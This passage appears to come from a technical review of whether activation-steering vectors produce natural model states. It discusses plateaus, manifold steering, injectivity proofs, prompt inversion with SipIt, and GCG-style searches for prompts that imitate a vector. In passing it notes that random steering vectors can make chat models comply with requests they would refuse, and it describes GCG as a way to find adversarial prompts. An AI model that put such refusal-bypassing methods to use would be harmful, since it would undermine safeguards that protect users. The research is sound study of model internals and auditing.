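The pushes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ from the average both have length 1.41 and move each number by one standard deviation. The first has $D^2 = 0.2/0.19 \approx 1.05$, so $D \approx 1.03$. The second has $D^2 = 3.8/0.19 = 20$, so $D \approx 4.47$. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, states near where the first push ends are about 13,000 times as common as states near where the second ends. Checking each number separately would miss this difference. Liu and Chen's check similarly missed planted pathways that worked through an abnormal combination of neurons.

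The distance $D$ of the whole activation is a weak test when the activation has thousands of dimensions. The average of $D^2$ over ordinary activations always equals the number of dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of $D^2$ is 64 if the activations are Gaussian, so a push with a $D^2$ of 20, which adds only about 20 on average, is hard to detect. Computing $D$ for the push alone is more informative, as is comparing the steered activation's projection onto the vector with the projections found in the corpus.

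Using $D$ to measure plausibility also assumes that all activations at the same distance are equally common. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly, following work that uses the distance to detect unusual inputs. The assumption fails badly if activations lie on a ring. The centre of the ring is the average, so its distance is 0 and it counts as the most plausible point, although no activation is there.

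### Activation plateaus and random vectors

Neither measure accounts for how later layers react, and they often react very weakly to small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's and measured the change in the output. The output barely changed within a "stable region", but a small further step at the region's edge changed it sharply. Models with random weights had no stable regions. The edges became sharper with more training and in larger models, and dissimilar prompts fell into different regions. Researchers also call the flat stretch around an activation an activation plateau.

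*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports an impression that random vectors do little at norms where trained vectors change the behaviour. Plateaus could explain this, since a random vector may stay on the plateau while a trained one of the same norm reaches the edge. A reader of the post suggested that the best norm $R$ is therefore the smallest one that escapes the plateau, and that searches using very small vectors might fail because they never leave it.

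On this account, a random vector is inert up to a certain norm but can have an effect beyond it. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding random vectors can make chat models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. A useful baseline therefore needs many random vectors at several norms, since a handful of samples could easily miss an uncommon effect.

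Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used plateaus to test whether a model treats certain directions specially. They took 30 short snippets of web text, rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded how far it had to turn before the activation near the end of the network moved by a set amount. In an example with directions for wealth and gender, the chosen directions had more effect than the random baseline on at least 63% of the snippets at every angle, though the random directions also had a considerable effect.

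Their main test used mixtures of two directions. Measure each push in units of what it takes to escape the plateau along that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's data fit a rule in which a push of $x$ along one direction and $y$ along the other escapes when

$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

An even mixture of total size $r$ has $x = y = r/\sqrt{2}$, so it escapes at $r = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. If $p = 2$, this is 1, and the mixture escapes at the same size as any other direction. If $p$ is larger, the mixture must be larger than either pure direction to escape, so the pure directions are special. The last column below follows from this formula.

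| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences of randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |

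The MELBO result only modestly favours the view that the directions are natural features, because the interval for $p$ almost includes 2 and the replication in five other models covered only contrastive directions. The values of $p$ may be small partly because the directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the features themselves and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

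The bottom row of the table shows that high corpus projections can be misleading. Activations on ordinary text vary most along those directions, so some passages score very highly on them, even though the directions have no special role in the model.

A high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also point out that plateaus might arise because later layers pull slightly abnormal activations back towards ordinary ones. If so, a steering vector would need a certain strength to overcome that correction, and ordinary text might not produce a behaviour that appears only beyond the plateau.

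Researchers can also use plateaus to test the steered activation itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) started from real activations, artificial ones built from sparse-autoencoder features, and random points. It pushed each towards another activation and counted the steps before the activation at layer 11 had moved by a fixed distance. The same test could start from a steered activation. If that activation sat on a plateau as wide as those around real activations, the model would be responding to it much as it does to a real one.

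### Why steered text falls apart

Strong steering usually makes text repetitive or incoherent. The common explanation is that it moves the activations outside the region they occupy on ordinary text. The theory in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's capability declines as steering moves the activation further from that region.

Strong steering can also degrade text without disrupting later layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model that calculates token scores directly from the steered activation. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens related to the target concept rises, peaks and then falls, because probability concentrates on the few tokens most strongly linked to the concept.

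Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to their respective logits. The middle token rises to 32% at strength 2, then falls to 14% at strength 4, where the third token has 84%. A model in that state would repeat one word endlessly. A useful middle range of strengths, like the one Mack found for MELBO, can therefore exist without any plateau or ordinary region, so gibberish at high strength is weak evidence that a vector is unnatural.

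### Restricting the push

Restricting the search is the most direct way to keep a vector close to ordinary activations. One commenter on the MELBO post considered searching only the directions in which activations vary on the given prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens has 20 activations per layer, so the search would cover at most 20 dimensions instead of thousands. The commenter abandoned the idea without testing it, partly because the search could still exaggerate a feature or put information at a token where it doesn't belong.

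Another commenter proposed whitening, which means rescaling activations so that they vary equally in all directions before fixing the length of the push. This amounts to replacing the constraint $\|\theta\| = R$ with

$$\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \theta = R^2.$$

In the example with correlation 0.9 and $R = 1$, the vector can have length 1.38 along $(1, 1)$ but only 0.32 along $(1, -1)$. The search can still find the unusual direction, $(1, -1)$, but only if the model reacts much more strongly to it than to $(1, 1)$. Neither commenter reported results.

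Other methods leave the vector unchanged and correct the activation afterwards. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the activation's original length and limits its projection to a set range. With everything else unchanged, these corrections made the text consistently more fluent when researchers steered models towards fear or sadness or away from toxic language. Such comparisons depend on how researchers measure fluency. Many use perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text, but *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) cites several studies in which it was an unreliable measure of quality. For example, endlessly repeated text has low perplexity because it is very predictable.

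Luo and colleagues replaced such rules with a learned model of what activations look like. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, on a billion activations from web text. To correct a steered activation, they mix it half and half with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result keeps much of the original content but looks more like an ordinary activation.

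The correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect, both for 500 sparse-autoencoder directions in Llama-3.1-8B and for three personality traits in its chat version. In tests of positive sentiment, it helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the average activation, and it worked better with larger diffusion models. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat one phrase about determining a method. With the correction, it wrote a complete sentence on the subject.

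Many of the steered behaviours therefore persist when the activations are moved back towards ordinary ones, which is evidence that they don't depend on the abnormal part of the steered state. The vectors in these experiments came from contrastive methods or sparse autoencoders. Applying the same correction to MELBO's Minecraft vector would be a good test of its error about wolves and raw fish, because the correction might remove the error and keep the Minecraft content.

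### Steering along a curve

Steering along a straight line can take activations outside the region they occupy on ordinary text, even when the line starts and ends inside that region. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activation lies.

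Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along straight lines with steering along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along each path. Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

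They scored each path by how far the model's answers departed from those it gives without intervention. For two sets of answer probabilities $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i},$$

which is 0 when they are identical. The "output energy" averages the distance to the nearest natural answer along the whole path, so lower is more natural. The curve's energy was lower on all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

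| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve | Match of optimised path to curve ($R^2$) | Match of straight line to curve ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For the last two columns, Wurgaft and colleagues ran the process in reverse, optimising activations so that the model's answers moved through a natural sequence. The optimised activations followed the curve much more closely than a straight line did. Optimisation can therefore find fairly ordinary states when its objective is to produce ordinary outputs, which MELBO's is not. However, the researchers confined the search to 32 of the directions in which the task's activations vary most, which guaranteed part of the agreement.

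Fitting these curves required knowing the concept and its order in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from activations without labels. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a general method for behaviours with no obvious order. It computes curved coordinates for the activations with polynomial kernel PCA and moves the activation in a straight line in those coordinates. It then converts the result back to an activation and restores whatever part of the original the coordinates did not capture.

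On multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, the curved method shifted the answers further than a straight push in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it raised the probability of wealth-seeking answers by 28 percentage points, compared with 15 for the straight push. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of answers that accept correction by 93 points, compared with 2. The exception was accepting correction in Llama, where the curved method raised the probability by 17 points and the straight push by 21.

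For open-ended text, another language model scored humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness from 0 to 100. The curved method did better than the straight push in three of eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. For humour in Llama, the curved method raised the score by 28 points, while the straight push raised it by 55. Staying closer to the ordinary region does not always produce a stronger effect, and a stronger effect would not by itself show that a vector is natural.

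### When the ordinary region is the wrong place to look

All these methods need an estimate of the ordinary region, and a good one is hard to get. With 2,048 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries. An estimate from 200 activations has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined until the researcher adds some assumption about the directions that the sample missed, which are often the directions in question when a vector looks unnatural.

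Learned models reduce the problem, but they can be large and are still imperfect. The largest diffusion model that Luo and colleagues trained for a language model of about 1 billion parameters had 3.3 billion. On a measure of the difference between generated and real activations, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.22 for two samples of real activations. It also treats each token separately, so it could accept a sequence of activations that are individually ordinary but never occur together, as might happen when steering adds the same vector at every token. Accuracy also drops in new settings. Replacing real activations with a diffusion model's reconstructions raised the prediction error of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.051, and that of the chat version, whose activations the diffusion model had not seen in training, by 0.086.

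Web text is unlikely to contain the trigger for a planted behaviour, so ranking web passages by projection could give low scores and no common theme even if the right prompt reliably produces the behaviour. If the auditor has the model's fine-tuning data, it is a better corpus to rank. Bodin and colleagues note that researchers already project candidate training data onto trait directions to flag examples likely to shift a model's behaviour.

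Restricting the search has the same drawback. Whitening shortens steering vectors in rare directions, and a density model may replace the state behind a planted behaviour with a more common one. If a behaviour persists after the correction, it did not depend on the abnormal part of the steered state. A behaviour that disappears may have been an artefact, or the correction may have removed a real state that was missing from the corpus.

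## Whether any prompt produces the same internal state

Ranking collected texts by projection can only find states that those texts produce. Mishra and colleagues instead considered every possible prompt, and proved that almost certainly none gives the unmodified model exactly the same activations as a steered model. Their proof extends an earlier result that no two prompts produce the same state in an unsteered model.

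### Injectivity

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, if the developers draw the starting weights at random and then train the model by gradient descent.

Write $h_W(s)$ for the last-token activation that a model with weights $W$ gives to prompt $s$. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations depends on the weights:

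$$D(W) = \|h_W(s) - h_W(s')\|^2.$$

This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because every part of the transformer is. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the two prompts the same activation with probability zero.

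Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and one prompt produces the activation $w^2$ and another produces $2w$. The two activations are equal only if $w$ is 0 or 2, and a random real number is almost never either.

The context length limits the number of prompts, so there are finitely many pairs, and the conclusion holds for all of them at once. Training preserves it because a gradient step almost never maps a region of weight space that has volume to one that has none. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding.

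Nikolaou and colleagues checked the result on 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found that no two prompts had the same last-token activation in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models and found no prompts with the same state at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number with activations rounded to 4 bits. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers, so at the usual 16 bits each it can take about $10^{19{,}728}$ values. Once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than values, so some must share a state, though finding two that do would be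 hopeless in practice.

### Recovering a prompt with SipIt

Each prompt produces a different internal state, so the state identifies the prompt. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to recover a prompt from one layer's activations at every token position. It works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at its position depends only on those tokens.

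Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on each token alone and finds that only "a" reproduces the first recorded activation. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" reproduces the second. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts of that length. SipIt also uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

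Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the prompt from inexact recorded activations if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens. For example, if the candidates had activations 0, 4 and 10, an error below 2 could not make SipIt choose the wrong one.

### Steered states and the holes between prompts

The function from prompts to activations cannot be surjective, meaning that some activations come from no prompt, because prompts are countable while activations form a continuous space. The states that prompts produce are isolated points in that space, and Mishra and colleagues call everything else a hole. Steering moves an activation from one of these points by some vector, and it would almost never land exactly on another, just as adding a random real number to 7 almost never gives a whole number.

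Mishra and colleagues proved three versions of this, for vectors of different origin.

If the weights and the steering vector are both random, the steered activation at any position almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce. The proof applies the argument about $D(W)$ to a distance that depends on both the weights and the vector.

A contrastive vector comes from the same weights as the activations it changes, so it isn't random. But it is made by adding and subtracting finitely many activations, so it is also a smooth function of the weights, and the argument still works if each set of texts contains at least two texts. If each set contained a single one-token text, with activations $(2, 5)$ and $(2, 2)$, the vector would be $(0, 3)$, and adding it to the second activation would give the first.

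The proof also assumes that no position has the same token in every text of a set. Chat templates break this condition because they start every prompt with the same marker. The result probably still holds, because the proof only needs one set of weights for which the steered and natural activations differ.

**Vectors chosen to force a match.** Given activations from two prompts, you can always choose a vector that turns one into the other. Mishra and colleagues proved that the match then almost surely breaks at the next token. For example, suppose activations are single numbers, and one prompt gives 3 and 4 at successive tokens while another gives 5 and 9. Adding 2 turns the 3 into 5, but it turns the 4 into 6, not 9.

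None of these theorems is stated for optimised vectors. A MELBO vector depends on the weights, so it isn't random in the required sense, and it isn't a difference of averages. The theorem on forced matches still seems to cover it if the researcher adds the vector at every position, as is usual. To match another prompt's activation at the first token, the vector must equal the difference between the two activations. If it does, then by the theorem the match breaks at the second token. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the vector was found, so optimised vectors appear to be no more or less reachable than contrastive ones.

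### The attempts to find a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that changes how readily a model refuses requests and one that gives it a persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary gave an activation close to the steered one.

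The program was then set to accept the nearest token at each position. In most cases it returned the original prompt exactly, and in the rest it returned a prompt that differed at only a few positions. The unsteered model answered these reconstructed prompts normally. Raising the steering strength didn't bring the activations nearer to those of other tokens.

Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can imitate. However, simple geometry predicts much the same result for any steering vector. Suppose the right token has the activation $(4, 1)$ and two others have $(9, 2)$ and $(1, 8)$. Steering by $(0, 3)$ gives $(4, 4)$, which is 3 away from the right token and at least 5 away from the others. Another token comes nearer only if its activation differs from the right token's in roughly the direction of the vector. SipIt also assumes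 that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so this test did not cover prompts with an added instruction, such as "Answer in German", before the question.

In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues lengthened the prompt by placing between 1 and 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. They then ran the unsteered model and measured how far its activations on the question and reply were from the steered model's. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added examples, even though the model often behaved like the steered one when given 32 or 64. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed flat.

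This shows that examples and the vector reach the behaviour through different overall states. They may still have some effect on the activation in common, because a long run of examples changes many things about an activation besides the behaviour. Suppose that the examples move an activation from $(4, 1)$ to $(8, 4)$, while steering moves it to $(4, 4)$. With the examples, the distance to the steered state grows from 3 to 4, even though they change the second number exactly as much as the vector does. Comparing the projections onto the steering vector would test for such a shared effect.

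Other attempts to reproduce the steered activations also failed, including an automatic prompt optimiser and a prefix of trainable vectors in place of real tokens. In a simpler test, Mishra and colleagues showed the Llama model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations on those words still didn't match the steered ones.

### Why exact unreachability cannot identify an artefact

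The copying test shows that different internal states can produce the same text, because a region of final activations can lead the model to pick the same token. A figure caption in the paper says that no real prompt produces steered behaviour, but the theorems rule out only a prompt that produces the same activations.

The theorems apply equally to interventions that make a model write gibberish and to those far too weak to matter. Adding a random vector with a length of one billionth almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, yet the model's output would hardly change. The smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between two prompts at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was a million times larger than that length.

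Checking whether any prompt produces exactly the same internal state cannot separate natural behaviours from artefacts, because every steering vector fails this test and so does every paraphrase. "Answer in German" and "Please reply in German" almost surely produce different activations, by injectivity, but nobody would conclude that German is an artefact of the first wording. Even the average of several natural activations almost surely matches no prompt's activation.

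The result still shows that successfully steering a model does not imply that a prompt could put it in the same state, though people sometimes make that inference. Mishra and colleagues recommend that evaluations report what someone can achieve by changing activations separately from what they can achieve with text alone.

In the dispute about artefacts, it is more useful to measure how close a steered state comes to a state that some prompt produces, and whether the remaining difference affects later layers. Mishra and colleagues leave this open, but they plan to study whether steered activations lie within some small distance of natural ones, and when rounding could make the two identical.

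### How closely steering can imitate a prompt

A distance means little without something to compare it with, and paraphrases provide a comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, recorded how much an instruction changes the activations on a reply, and then how much steering changes them. Calling these changes $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$, they computed

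$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}.$$

This number is 0 if steering has exactly the prompt's effect and 1 if the steered activations are as far from the prompted ones as unsteered activations are. In the case above, the examples change the activation by $(4, 3)$ and the vector changes it by $(0, 3)$, which gives $4/5 = 0.8$. For comparison, they computed the same number for different instructions that ask for the same trait.

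Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered and prompted activations in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the trait of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The best steering method added vectors at every layer, with a strength that varied from token to token. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a paraphrase of the prompt. However, they had trained these vectors to imitate the prompt's activations, an objective that MELBO doesn't have.

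Vectors added at a single layer did much worse at that layer. Their score there was above 1, meaning the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. In later layers the score fell below 1. One reason for the high score at the steered layer is that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering shifts every token equally. The drop in later layers suggests that they partly correct the abnormal state, so comparing states only at the steered layer may exaggerate how unnatural the steering is.

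Prompts also act partly like steering vectors. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two different instructions, such as asking for a story's topic or its emotion. They then looked for a rule that would turn the activations under one instruction into those under the other. The simplest rule, adding the same vector to every input's activations, explained more of the change than any of the more complex terms they added to it. That vector is a contrastive vector for the two instructions.

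When Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced one activation with a version shifted by a fixed vector, the model's answers moved towards those it gives under the other instruction. Rules that also rotated, stretched and mixed the dimensions came closer. A fixed vector is therefore a good first approximation to what an instruction does, but it misses part of the effect. They tested short instructions at the last prompt token and did not test optimised vectors.

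An exact match is possible for a smaller part of the computation, a single attention head, whose output is a weighted average of values taken from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of the question has the value 2, an added prompt token has the value 6, and both have equal weight. Without the added token, the head would give the same output if steering gave the last token the value 4 and twice the weight. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proved that, under mild conditions, some change to the last token's activation does both.

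This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' theorems, because a head can produce the same output from many states. The proof also holds the rest of the model fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not extend it to a whole model. The required change depends on the prompt and on the activation that reads it. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu found that the errors grew as that activation moved away from the one they had used, and tended to grow as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions.

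### Steering and examples as shifts in one belief

If many states can produce the same behaviour, steering and prompting might differ in most respects but change the same underlying quantity. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue that this quantity is the model's belief in a concept, for example that it should answer as a person who loves music. By "belief" they mean the probability that the model implicitly gives to the concept. In Bayesian terms, they propose that steering changes the model's prior belief, while examples in a prompt supply evidence that updates it.

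They work with the odds $o$, the probability of the concept divided by the probability that it doesn't apply. Their formula is

$$\log o = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{\kappa},$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The other four numbers are fitted to the model's answers: $b$ is the starting belief, $a$ is the effect of the vector, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\kappa$, which is below 1, makes each further example count for less. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when $\log o$ passes zero.

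Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples, because $\sqrt{36} = 6$. At strength 1 the starting point rises to −4, so it needs 16 examples. At strength 2 it needs 4. Steering shifts the learning curve without changing how much each example adds to the log odds.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They varied the number of examples, up to 128, and the strength of a contrastive vector. They then fitted the formula on some strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and observed numbers of examples at which the behaviour takes over had a correlation of 0.97. They reported similar results for milder personas,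 such as an interest in music, and for a task whose examples swapped the labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences.

A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, so the correlations alone don't show much about the mechanism. The better evidence is that the two effects add up in log odds, because we wouldn't expect a vector that worked by an unrelated route to trade off against examples so regularly. However, the formula was fitted to averages over many questions, so the fit is weak evidence about individual answers.

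The account also holds only over a moderate range of steering strengths, beyond which the behaviour no longer changes steadily. Steering had a clear effect in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues studied only contrastive vectors and concepts that are either present or absent. They also computed vectors from prompts with several examples, expecting a stronger effect, but found a weaker one when they scaled all the vectors to the same length. That result would be hard to explain if examples simply moved the activation further along the same direction.

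Mishra and colleagues argue that the two methods cannot be mechanistically equivalent because no sequence of examples can reproduce the steered activations. This rules out identical states, but the belief account requires only that the states share one quantity. If the belief in the earlier example depended only on the second number, the states $(4, 4)$ and $(8, 4)$ would express the same belief even though they are 4 apart. Neither group has tested whether such a quantity exists inside the model.

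Prefix steering gives another reason to look for a prompt that produces the same internal state. Zhu and Zhu found that a vector often kept much of its effect when they added it only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few. In some tests the vector set the format of the final answer, and its effect lasted through the working that came before the answer. They suggest that this brief steering may change a lasting, belief-like state, or may only change the first few words, which then guide the rest. Their experiments don't distinguish these explanations. If the opening words carry the effect, an unsteered model that starts from the same words should continue in much the same way, which would be easy to check.

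If a vector fits the belief account, a prompt with enough examples would produce the same behaviour, which would support the natural reading. No one has tested the account on MELBO vectors. Researchers could add the Minecraft vector at several strengths to prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4 or more Minecraft answers, and check whether each increase in strength reduces the number of examples needed as the formula predicts. If it did, the vector would be acting much as context does, whether or not any prompt produces the same internal state. If examples made no difference to the strength needed, the vector would probably be working through a mechanism that prompts don't use.

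## Searching for a prompt that does what the vector does

Almost no steered state has an exact match among prompts, but an auditor could still use a prompt that comes close, or one that only produces the same replies. In 2024 a reader of the MELBO post proposed a way to look for such a prompt. Researchers would train a batch of steering vectors, search over tokens for a text with the same effect as each vector, and then check that the text still produces the behaviour and is not "totally wacky". A language model could do part of the check by scoring how probable the text is. The reader suspected that a vector is off-manifold if nothing close to a prompt can reproduce it.

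Another participant replied that a search over tokens is very flexible, which makes this a fairly weak test. How weak depends on what the text has to match. There are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so choosing one supplies about 312 bits of information. Getting a model to write German takes far fewer bits, and a great many of these sequences, most of them meaningless, would probably do it. But a single activation in a small model holds about 2,000 numbers. If they varied independently, matching just their signs would take 2,000 bits, over six times what the text can supply. A text that produces the same behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than one whose activations closely match the steered ones.

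### Greedy coordinate gradient

Gradient descent can't improve a text the way it improves a steering vector, because tokens are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), introduced in 2023 to find adversarial prompts, uses gradients only to suggest token swaps, then tests them on the model.

The trick that makes gradients usable, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, is to rewrite the model's first step. A model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a row of numbers, in a table $W_E$. The lookup gives the same result as the product $e\,W_E$, where $e$ is a row with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. A product has a gradient, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$ has one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token stood at this position. The search then repeats four steps:

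1. Compute these estimates for every position in the text.
2. For each position, keep a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Build a batch of candidate texts, each of which replaces one token, at a random position, with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose the text is "x x" with a loss of 5, and the shortlist for the first position contains "hallo" and "bitte". The program runs the model on "hallo x" and "bitte x" and finds losses of 4.5 and 3. It keeps "bitte x", although the gradient had ranked "hallo" higher.

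The gradient is often wrong in this way. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to find short prompts that strongly activate particular sparse-autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 2B. The swaps that helped were hardly more likely to have high gradient rankings than low ones, although the top-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The search also got stuck easily. Repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the direction's highest activation on a large collection of texts, so a failed search is poor evidence that no suitable prompt exists.

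### Matching a steered state

GCG normally searches for a text that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen sentence. ActGCG, a variant by Akar at ETH Zürich, uses the same search method to look for a text that reproduces the activations a steering vector would cause.

The method compares activations at a few fixed positions in the chat template. The template adds the same tokens after every question, and these are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to reply.

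To build the target, the program runs the model on a question $x$ with no extra text. At each of four layers $\ell$ (layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B) it adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the activation at every template position $p$, and stores the result as $t_{\ell,p}$. Each layer has its own contrastive vector $v_\ell$, made from German and English versions of the same questions and answers. The program then looks for a suffix $s$, a row of 20 tokens placed after the question, that minimises

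$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\| a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\|_2^2,$$

where $a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s)$ is the activation that the unsteered model produces when it reads the question followed by the suffix.

In the two-number example, the question gives the activation $(4, 1)$ and the vector is $(0, 3)$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the target is $(4, 4)$. A suffix that leaves the activation unchanged has a loss of 9. One that moves it to $(5, 3)$ has a loss of 2, which is better even though the first number has moved away from its target.

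The suffix starts as 20 copies of the letter x. The search runs for 250 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, for a total of 128,000 texts. Afterwards the model receives the question and the suffix as ordinary input, with no edits to its activations.

The target is probably easier to imitate because it covers only the template tokens, whereas steering usually continues through the whole reply. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts change some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, so a uniform push on every token of a question is probably hard to reproduce with text. One of Akar's side experiments fits this explanation. In it, the optimised text came before the question instead of after it, so the text could also affect the question's tokens. With $\alpha = 2$, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 60.0% of the time when the target covered only the template tokens, but 33.3% when it covered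 the question as well.

### The German results

Akar tested each method on 30 English questions that were not used to build the vectors. A reply counted as German if a language-detection program classified it as German and it did not just repeat itself. For every method in the table except the vector, the search ran separately for each question.

| Method, on Gemma-2-2B | German replies |
|---|---|
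| Steering vector added at the template tokens | 90.0% |
| ActGCG suffix | 86.7% |
| Cosine-based suffix, read at the template tokens | 53.3% |
| Cosine-based suffix, read at the last prompt token | 40.0% |
| GCG suffix, aimed at a fixed German sentence | 36.7% |

The closest earlier alternative is the cosine-based method. It targets a set cosine similarity between the activations and the steering vector, and uses no other information about the activations. The fixed sentence was "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:").

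The suffix produced German replies to 26 of the 30 questions, and the vector it imitated did so for 27. Thirty questions are too few to tell whether the suffix is slightly worse, since a rate of 86.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. The gap between the suffix and the fixed-sentence search is too large to be chance, but it may depend on the sentence and the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, the search with the same sentence reached 83.3% and ActGCG reached 96.7%. Akar suggests trying a range of German sentences. ActGCG also reached 100% on Llama-3.2-3B and 96.7% on Qwen3-4B.

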